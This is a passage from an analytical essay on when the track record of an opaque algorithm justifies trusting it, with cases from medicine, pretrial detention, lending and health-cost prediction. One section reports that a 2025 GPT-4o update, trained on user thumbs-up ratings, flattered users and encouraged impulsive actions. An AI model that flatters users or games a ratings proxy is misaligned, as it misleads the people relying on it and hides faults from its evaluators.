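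Durán argues that the result still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by carefully choosing the data and settings. The example is good evidence against trusting a test score but weaker evidence against trusting a long record in use, because Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would have survived a larger and more varied set of faces.

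Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep sending patients from that postcode for surgery they don't need. Overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it, not Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence.

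In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their list is open to additions and that they never meant to rank its items. This makes their view easier to defend but harder to use. If a hospital's experts approve of an algorithm that has failed a robustness check, the hospital gets no guidance on which evidence should prevail. The view partly answers Duede, since it never relied on past success alone. But Durán now defines reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up, and Duede's complaint is that this range is hard to establish when the model is opaque.

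### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known test of the claim that explanations aren't needed is a project from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one set of records, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted total of the inputs into a probability.

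The researchers also tried a method that produced readable rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, and it arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent those patients home without that care.

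Held-out data couldn't expose the problem, because the patients in it had received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it. A model that gives them all a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the old records. If a hospital relies on that estimate to send 1,000 such patients home, 100 more of them will die.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't find out which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. For instance, pregnant women might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It also had a weight that made asthma look protective, but they could see that weight and change it.

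Later work supported their caution. Caruana and colleagues returned to a second set of records from the project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of facts. The model had 46 single terms and ten pairs, and a doctor could look at all of them.

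The asthma pattern was there again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In the abstract of his talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the networks of the 1990s had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules didn't include either condition.

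London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, which is what its data recorded. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care, which is a different question. He concludes that people should match the data to the decision and test the algorithm on that decision, which doesn't require understanding the algorithm.

His diagnosis is correct, and it fits the first premise. Records from hospitals that gave asthmatic patients intensive care are not evidence of how those patients would fare at a hospital that sends them home. But the researchers learned of the mismatch by reading a rule. They could have found it without inspecting any model, by asking how hospitals had treated each group of patients, though they would have had to think of asthma, chest pain and heart disease themselves. A clinical trial might also have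 exposed the problem, at some risk to its patients. An explanation was the safest way to discover that a good record didn't apply, though not the only way.

The researchers' caution may also have done harm, since an AUC of 0.86 is much better than 0.77 and more accurate predictions might have saved other patients. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the neural networks, so nobody knows whether rejecting them prevented more deaths than it caused.

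### Drugs that nobody can explain

London treats drugs as a precedent for black boxes, while Rodu and Baiocchi use them to argue the opposite. They write that government agencies don't typically approve a drug based on a randomised trial alone, but also require a detailed hypothesis about how the drug's mechanism produces its effect.

US practice is closer to London's description. By law, manufacturers must provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. If nobody knows a drug's mechanism, federal rules require the manufacturer to say so on the label, as makers of lithium do. Aspirin is older than modern drug regulation, so the antidepressants known as selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors are a better example of what regulators expect. They were approved under modern rules, and their mechanism is still unclear, as Hatherley and colleagues note.

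Rodu and Baiocchi are right that drug companies rarely test compounds at random and that a hypothesis usually guides the research. But having a hypothesis is much weaker than knowing the mechanism, and it predicts success poorly. London cites estimates that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and that half of those that reach the final and largest stage of trials fail there.

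The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard for black boxes, because a score on old records is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reports that most AI medical devices had until then reached the US market after their makers showed the Food and Drug Administration that they were substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Lithium is a precedent for trusting a black box that has passed good trials, and most of these devices had not passed any.

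### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her argument depends on a distinction, summarised by Rodu and Baiocchi, between interpretable and explainable models. People can read an interpretable model directly and compare it with what they know about the subject, as with the pneumonia curves. An explainable model is a black box with an explanation added afterwards. Rudin warns against relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions and urges researchers to develop interpretable models where none yet exist.

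Her position is most persuasive if interpretable models are about as accurate as black boxes, because using them would then avoid the extra missed cancers in London's argument. They often are that accurate on data in a table with one row per person and one column per fact. On the second set of pneumonia records, the readable model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. Caruana (2022) quotes a reoffending study, co-written by Rudin, in which the best interpretable models did roughly as well as the best black boxes.

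Interpretable models are harder to build for images and genetic sequences. A scan may contain millions of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. Babic and colleagues expect that allowing only interpretable models would exclude deep learning altogether, along with its benefits.

Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are a bad compromise. The usual method is to fit a second, simpler model to the black box's outputs and present it as the explanation. But if the simple model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree in 95% of cases, in the other 5% the explanation supports a decision that the black box didn't make. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", in which doctors feel that they understand the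 algorithm better but don't, and may become overconfident.

Durán and Jongsma make a related objection. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. They present this as a problem for transparency in general, but it doesn't affect Rudin's proposal. The computer calculates the risk from the curves in the pneumonia model, so no second program is needed to explain the calculation.

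Babic and colleagues disagree with Rudin about the remedy. They think regulators should stop asking for explanations of most medical algorithms and instead ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least when the risk is high. They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If an algorithm's estimates of kidney damage determined who got one of a few dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate model so that everyone could see the rules in advance.

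Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability more broadly. They accept that, given the comparison with drugs, black boxes should not be banned outright. But they dispute London's inference that a more accurate algorithm will make patients healthier. Doctors have to act on the algorithm's output, and they may ignore a black box they distrust. They may also need to know why it marked part of an image before they can judge whether that part matters.

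A less accurate model could lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors on their own are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 90%, and a readable model in 88%. Doctors follow the black box half the time and the readable model 80% of the time. If their choice to follow a model has nothing to do with the case, they will be right in 85% of cases with the black box (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80) and in 86.4% with the readable model (0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 80). The black box could easily lead to better decisions instead, for example if readable reasons persuaded doctors to accept the readable model's mistakes.

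A trial can answer this question by measuring how patients fare when their doctors use each tool. London also asks for such trials, so he and his critics disagree less about what would count as evidence than about which tool to prefer until that evidence is available.

### What agnosis requires

People can object to a black box even if they believe its predictions. Rodu and Baiocchi's fourth condition, agnosis, covers these objections too, because it requires stakeholders to accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs. To find out whether a problem meets this condition, someone must ask the stakeholders what they believe about the problem, help them state those beliefs clearly, and then ask whether they would accept an algorithm that violated them.

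Stakeholders can't check whether a black box violates their beliefs, so they have to accept in advance that it may. A company choosing which of three advertisements to show each visitor can usually accept that, since it wants sales and doesn't care why an advertisement works. Scientists running an experiment usually can't, because their purpose is to compare the results with what they already believe about causes.

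An algorithm's good record can give people a reason to revise a factual belief. Meteorologists had expected that forecasting a storm's strength would require fine detail about its core, and DeepMind's two-day forecasts were evidence against this. But when an algorithm contradicts a belief, the conflict can also be a useful warning. Doctors were right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, even though patient records seemed to show otherwise.

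A record of accuracy has much less bearing on moral beliefs. Someone who thinks race should play no part in a credit score isn't predicting that scores using race will be inaccurate, so showing that such scores are accurate doesn't address their objection.

Algorithms can also contain moral judgements that nobody has stated. Véliz and colleagues point out that if a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, doctor and patient may be unable to tell how much weight it gives to a longer life as against less pain. Durán and Jongsma respond that a system can present several treatments and their risks, and leave the choice to the patient. That would help with medical treatment because patients can refuse it, but defendants can't refuse a criminal sentence.

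### A flawless predictor

Rodu and Baiocchi imagine an algorithm that predicts reoffending perfectly, but by morally repugnant means. They don't specify the means, but suppose a court's algorithm relies on secret recordings of defendants talking to their lawyers. It identifies everyone who would commit another violent crime and nobody else. There are no errors to measure, correct or tolerate, so the other three conditions raise no difficulty. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to how the algorithm works.

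Many people would object that it is wrong for a court to use such recordings, whatever the benefit. Rodu and Baiocchi call these concerns deontological, meaning that they are about whether an action is itself right and not only about its results. A defender of the algorithm could answer that it prevents violent crimes and never detains anyone who would have been harmless.

Both sides need to know about the recordings, because even someone who cares only about results would want to count the harm done if defendants stopped speaking honestly to their lawyers. If the algorithm is a black box, its perfect record looks the same whether it uses secret recordings or lawful evidence. It is hard to dispute Rodu and Baiocchi's modest conclusion that stakeholders would need to know how the algorithm makes its predictions so that they could debate it.

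Meeting that demand does not always require understanding the whole algorithm. A list of its inputs would reveal the recordings. But a list of innocent-looking inputs would be less reassuring, because a complex algorithm can combine a postcode with other facts in a way that closely tracks race.

### Reasons for the person punished

Rodu and Baiocchi also ask whether a court owes a defendant more than the statement that an algorithm predicts a high probability of reoffending. They point out that people's reasons for acting matter in criminal law. A court will punish murder more severely than negligent homicide, even though the defendant caused a death in both cases.

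One purpose of giving reasons is to let defendants correct mistakes. If a court says it relied on three earlier convictions, a defendant can show that one of them belongs to someone else with the same name. A court that uses a black box could still let defendants inspect and correct the data about them, but they wouldn't know which errors had affected the score, or by how much.

Another purpose of giving reasons is to show that the punishment is deserved. Even a flawless prediction can't do that, because courts punish people for what they have done, not for what they are going to do. A real algorithm's record is even less suitable as a reason, since it describes a group. The fact that 60% of people with the same score reoffended doesn't show what this defendant did or why.

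The usual reply is that human judges are black boxes too. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If courts accept judges despite this, it seems unfair to expect more of an algorithm.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision a good one. A judge's written reasons may poorly explain how the judge arrived at a sentence but still justify it. If they don't justify it, an appeal court can reject them. The defendant is entitled to that justification, and an account of the judge's psychology wouldn't replace it.

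A court might try to use a black-box algorithm and still give reasons for its sentences by letting the judge see the algorithm's score and then write reasons in the ordinary way. If those reasons would support the same sentence without the score, the score was unnecessary. Otherwise, nobody has given a justification for some part of the defendant's sentence.

Making the algorithm readable solves only part of the problem. If a published formula adds two points for being under 25, defendants can see the rule and argue against it, which is an advantage over a black box. But a court cannot blame anyone for being young. The duty to give reasons therefore counts against basing punishment on predictions at all, and a black box makes matters worse by hiding which predictions a defendant would need to challenge.

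Most uses of algorithms don't involve blame, and the duty is lighter there. Durán and Jongsma discuss an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. If the algorithm is reliable, both groups are justified in believing that the risk is higher, but they can't decide from the prediction alone whether to treat at once or wait. The doctors should be able to give the parents reasons for the treatment they propose, and they can do so without knowing how the algorithm detected the risk.

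## Outcomes that are missing or stand in for something else

A good record can justify trust in an algorithm only if someone can compile that record. Rodu and Baiocchi consider measurement the most fundamental of their four conditions. Let x* be the facts about a future case, f̂(x*) the algorithm's prediction and y* the actual outcome. Measurement holds if people can calculate g(y*, f̂(x*)) to within a reasonable tolerance, where g is an agreed measure of how close the prediction came to the outcome.

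Held-out test data already includes the outcome y*. Once the algorithm is in use, someone has to observe y*, and it has to be the outcome that stakeholders care about. Some outcomes are observed late, since a borrower may take years to default, and others never occur because the decision prevents them. Organisations may also record something that is easier to measure than the outcome that matters. Sometimes people use an algorithm in order to avoid measuring anything.

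Missing outcomes aren't always a serious problem. A film service never learns whether a customer would have enjoyed a film it didn't recommend. Rodu and Baiocchi think this hardly matters, since the service has plenty of other films to offer and makes its money from recommendations that customers accept. Missing outcomes matter much more when they are those of people in jail.

### Defendants whom nobody releases

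Suppose an algorithm releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 70 of those released reoffend. It detains the other 300, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the usual machine learning term for a recorded outcome).

The algorithm was right about the 630 people who were released and did not reoffend. If a share r of the 300 detained defendants would have reoffended, the share of correct decisions is (630 + 300r)/1,000. That share ranges from 63% if none of them would have reoffended to 93% if all of them would have. The other error rates also depend on r.

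| Share of detained who would have reoffended | Correct decisions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 66% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 78% | 19% | 32% | 50% |
| 100% | 93% | 0% | 19% | 100% |

The easiest figure for a court to publish is the share of released defendants who did not reoffend, which is 90%. But that figure would be the same whether all or none of the 300 people in jail would have reoffended. The court therefore can't tell whether the algorithm does better than releasing everyone, which would be right more often if fewer than half of the detained defendants would have reoffended. Even with a million defendants in the same proportions, the algorithm's share of correct decisions could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

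The problem affects many people. More than 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

Selective labels can also make an unfair system look fair. One common fairness test compares groups by how often their members who would repay a loan get one. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender who runs this test only on accepted applicants will always find no difference between groups, because everyone in the sample got a loan.

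The lender could instead predict how the refused applicants would have behaved and add those predictions to its records. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this distorts the measured difference between two groups' repayment rates by

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error of its predictions for the people it refused. Say the lender refuses half of one group and a tenth of the other, and overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among the refused applicants in both. It will overestimate the first group's overall repayment rate by 5 points and the second's by only 1. The prediction errors are the same in both groups, but they still change the comparison by 4 points.

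### Borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

Human judges differ in how many people they release, so one judge may release a defendant whom another would detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 108 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 84 fail to return. An analyst has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and removes the 100 riskiest. If 40 of those 100 had failed to return, 68 failures remain among the other 800. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with 16 fewer failures. The analyst can observe all the outcomes used in this comparison because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants.

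The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, as they will if the court assigns cases at random. The judges must also differ in leniency. Even then, the analyst can't test a policy that releases more people than the more lenient judge, and learns nothing about the 100 defendants whom that judge detained. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, contraction can't show whether the judges are right.

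The same five researchers studied pretrial decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018). They had records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

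In a simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime, which in this study mainly meant failures to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers had to fill in outcomes for the jailed defendants, so they assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded history. That may be too optimistic, because a judge can notice things in the courtroom that aren't in the file. The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't need this assumption, and it also favoured the algorithm. No court had used the algorithm, however, so the 24.7% is an estimate rather than a measured result.

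### Ranges that are narrow enough to use

Analysts who don't want to guess the missing outcomes can report a range, such as 63% to 93%. They can narrow it by assuming limits on the missing outcomes. If everyone agrees that between 10% and 40% of the detained defendants would have reoffended, the share of correct decisions lies between 66% and 75%. The court's data can't confirm those limits, but stating them lets a public defender and a prosecutor debate them.

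A court often wants to know only whether a new policy would be better than its current one, and the range of possible answers to that question can be much narrower. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe that cases both policies would reject don't affect which policy is more accurate, because the policies are either both right or both wrong about each of those people, whatever the person would have done.

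Suppose a new algorithm would detain 250 of the 300 people now in jail and release the other 50. Of the 700 people who went free, it would detain 20 who reoffended and 30 who didn't. Calculated separately, the current policy's accuracy is between 63% and 93%, and the new one's is between 62% and 92%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the new policy could be anything from 31 points worse to 29 points better.

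But the two policies disagree about only 100 people. Among the 50 whom only the new policy would detain, it makes 10 more mistakes than the current one. Among the 50 whom only the new policy would release, it could make anywhere from 50 more mistakes to 50 fewer. So its accuracy is between 6 percentage points lower and 4 points higher than the current policy's. The court's decision now depends on whether more than 30 of those 50 people would stay out of trouble. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that ranges calculated without further assumptions tend to be uninformative, and in this example the court still doesn't know which policy is better.

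A court can find out which of two release policies makes fewer mistakes by randomly assigning defendants to them. Suppose each policy handles 10,000 people. Policy A releases 7,000, of whom 700 reoffend, and policy B releases 7,500, of whom 800 reoffend. Let N be the number in each group who would not reoffend if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the policies are compared. A wrongly detains N − 6,300 people and B wrongly detains N − 6,700, which is 400 fewer. B also wrongly releases 100 more people, so overall it makes 300 fewer mistakes, give or take about 170 for chance.

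Ben-Michael and colleagues developed methods for this kind of comparison and applied them to a trial that randomized whether judges saw a pretrial risk score. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* explains that these methods can estimate the difference between systems that actually made decisions, but can only give bounds for a system that made none. A vendor therefore can't get such an estimate by running its algorithm on the records of someone else's trial.

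It is harder to determine whether any possible algorithm would be better than the current one. In the newest work on this question, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, October 2026) studies the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making another of these three worse. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how close the two groups' rates of favourable decisions are.

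The method can identify a region that must contain the frontier without assuming why some outcomes are missing. It can also check whether the current algorithm could be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If the algorithm couldn't be, the method can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This is a surprisingly strong result from incomplete data, and it could help someone who has to show a regulator that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't yet apply the method to real cases.

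Locating the frontier exactly requires two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded facts, those whose outcomes are missing are no different on average from the rest. The second is that people of every kind have some chance of having their outcomes recorded. Human judges probably violate the first assumption, since they respond to things that aren't in the file. An algorithm that detains everyone above a cut-off satisfies it, because only recorded facts affect its decisions, but violates the second, because it never releases anyone above the cut-off.

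### Releasing some people by lottery

Random decisions satisfy both assumptions. In Rodu and Baiocchi's example, a company has three advertisements and can observe each visitor's response to only one. If every visitor has some chance of seeing each advertisement, the company can estimate how similar visitors respond to all three. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that decision makers who learn from selective labels need some randomness to avoid making bias worse.

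In the pretrial example, the court could release 30 of the 300 high-risk defendants by lottery. If 12 of them reoffend, the court can estimate that 40% of the whole group would reoffend if released, give or take about 17 percentage points. The algorithm's accuracy is then probably between 70% and 80%, a much narrower range than 63% to 93%.

For a lender, such a lottery is just a business expense. The lender in the earlier example avoided selective labels by lending to everyone, and the 150 loans it would normally have refused cost it a net $210,000. Making a random tenth of those loans would have cost about $21,000. A lender may benefit from taking more chances early on. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) finds that, in a simplified model that ignores differences between applicants, the best policy starts with a lenient threshold and makes it stricter as outcomes accumulate,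 because the lender learns less from each new outcome than from the one before.

For a court, the lottery would mean 12 more offences, against victims who never agreed to take part. It would also spare 18 people from being jailed for no good reason, and many more in later years if it shows that the threshold is too strict. People who object to the lottery also have to defend continuing to detain 300 people based on a prediction that nobody can check. A court could reduce the risk by holding the lottery only among defendants just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those with the highest scores.

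Sometimes a lottery is not an option. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them (57%) would have recovered with continued treatment. Many died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery. Others died of other causes, such as the failure of several organs. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

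Shen and colleagues used expert opinion as a substitute for the missing outcomes. Three to five specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different chances of recovery to patients whose outcomes were unknown. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts might be too pessimistic, as the treating doctors might have been, so their agreement with a model is much weaker evidence than a recovery would be. The study does show that a hospital choosing between these models on known outcomes alone would be ignoring more than half of its patients.

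### A health programme that predicted cost

An organisation can have a complete record and still measure the wrong thing if it relies on a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. In a well-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for a programme offering extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year.

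The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score where automatic enrolment began, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients.

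This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients at the same level of illness. People who have trouble getting care cost less, however much they need it. The researchers estimated that if the programme had enrolled equally sick patients at the same rate regardless of race, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

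The researchers also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

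Anyone who had judged the original algorithm by its predictions of cost would have approved it. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with a second outcome, the chronic conditions in patients' records, and they didn't need to understand how it calculated the scores. This outcome is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

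Rodu and Baiocchi advise choosing a proxy that tracks the real outcome closely. That is a useful start, but correlation isn't enough. Suppose each condition costs $1,000 a year to treat in one group and $750 in another. Within each group, cost tracks illness perfectly. But treating a patient with four conditions in the second group costs the same as treating a patient with three in the first, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly would rank them as equally ill.

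*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise. It gives the example of arrest as a proxy for offending, where the difference isn't random. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) include such systematic differences in what they call target variable bias, and note that these differences can interact with selective labels.

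The pretrial example has both problems. A court that counts 70 reoffenders among 700 released defendants has usually counted people whom the police arrested again. The researchers and journalists who argued over a risk score called COMPAS also counted arrests. If 20% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second, the arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. An algorithm that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood twice as risky. Releasing more defendants by lottery wouldn't correct this, because the court would still be counting arrests.

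### An update that users liked

Chatbot developers judge new versions by their outcomes, much as lenders judge algorithms that decide who gets a loan. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

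OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI trained the model by rewarding responses that scored well on several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and the company believes that the added signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

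OpenAI then evaluated the model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, though none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user data over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

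The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few organisations can correct an algorithm so quickly. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect a great many of them, including some who were asking for deeply personal advice.

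OpenAI used user ratings in both the training and the test. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and the flattery will then look like an improvement in a test based on those ratings. A larger test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the problem. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term ratings can miss later effects, such as a user regretting that they followed a response.

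User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the fault after the release. The testers' impressions were useful because they didn't depend on the same ratings. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is a proxy or a tester's judgement and the user comparisons look good. That policy will sometimes delay good updates, because testers can be wrong too.

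### Posts and patients that nobody checks

OpenAI wanted to know how its users were faring but measured something else. Other organisations use a prediction as the measurement. The Pew Research Center did this when it studied which members of Congress had written about sexual misconduct on Facebook, using 44,792 posts from the last three months of 2017.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2018) describes how two researchers independently labelled the same 50 posts and agreed on every one. The team then labelled 500 more and used them to train a classifier that combined many decision trees. Posts on the subject were rare, and a random sample of 500 would have contained only about six, so the researchers included extra posts with relevant keywords and adjusted for this later. The procedure identified 551 posts on the subject, or 1.2% of the total.

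Rodu and Baiocchi write that the researchers then spot-checked a few of the remaining posts. Pew instead describes cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on some of the posts they had already labelled and tested it on the others. In these tests, 97% of the posts the classifier flagged were relevant, and it found 95% of the relevant posts. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 17 of the 551 posts were irrelevant and the classifier missed about 28 relevant ones.

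Errors on that scale couldn't have changed the main finding. Lam, Hughes and van Kessel (2018) reported in *There's a large gender gap in congressional Facebook posts about sexual misconduct* that 72% of the women and 37% of the men had raised the issue at least once. Pew's figures imply that the study covered roughly 100 women and 390 men. Even if each false alarm had wrongly counted a different woman and each missed post had left out a different man, the corrected figures would have been about 55% of the women and 44% of the men.

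The 95% figure may be too high, because a sample chosen partly by keyword contains few posts that discuss misconduct in unexpected words. A random check of posts the classifier had rejected would have tested this directly, but the sample would have needed to be large. If researchers had read 500 of the roughly 44,000 rejected posts and found nothing relevant, up to 0.6% of the rejected posts, or about 265, could still have been relevant.

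A small check was acceptable mainly because a mistake would have done little harm. The finding was also unsurprising, and Rodu and Baiocchi think the researchers would have investigated further if men had seemed to post more than women. Pew wanted to know about groups, so it didn't need to find out which posts the classifier had got wrong. The posts also remained available, so anyone who doubted the result could read more of them later.

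Rodu and Baiocchi imagine an automated system that replaces a telephone nurse and tells people with mild symptoms whether to seek further help. Suppose it tells 9,500 callers to stay at home. The hospital has a nurse phone 200 of them at random, and she finds that two need treatment. From this, the hospital can estimate that about 95 of the 9,500 need treatment, and an administrator responsible for the whole service may consider that rate acceptable. The nurse can help the two patients she found, but the hospital can't tell from the estimate who the other 93 or so are.

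Measurement fails for each of those patients because the prediction replaced the diagnosis that would have shown it was wrong. Correcting the algorithm next month won't help them either. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore conclude that the same system can meet all four conditions for an administrator and fail for a patient.

Their rule would then require a model that people can judge by how it works, but they know of none that can effectively replace measurement. That leaves measurement itself. A hospital could, for example, have a nurse speak to every caller whose symptoms might be dangerous and use the algorithm only for minor complaints such as blocked noses. Even checking every case protects patients only if the check comes before they act on the advice. If the nurse phones the next morning, the hospital will have a complete record of the system's mistakes, but a caller with an undiagnosed heart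 attack will have gone all night without urgent care.

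## Decisions that change the outcome, and conditions that change before a fix

Even if a hospital follows up every patient, its records can mislead anyone judging an algorithm whose predictions affected what happened. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 40% chance of a heart attack if untreated. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 200 have heart attacks instead of 400. The 20-point gap between the predicted 40% and the observed 20% is the benefit of acting on the prediction, but an auditor may take it as evidence that the algorithm overestimates risk.

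A prediction is performative if people act on it in a way that changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors formalised the idea in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the population of cases that arises after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. An ordinary held-out test assumes that this population is the same whichever model the hospital chooses, but under performative prediction it depends on the model.

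Predictions can also bring about the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, which makes the loan harder to repay. In hospitals, a prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The model looks accurate in both cases, even if the outcome would not have happened without the prediction.

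### Harm that looks like accuracy

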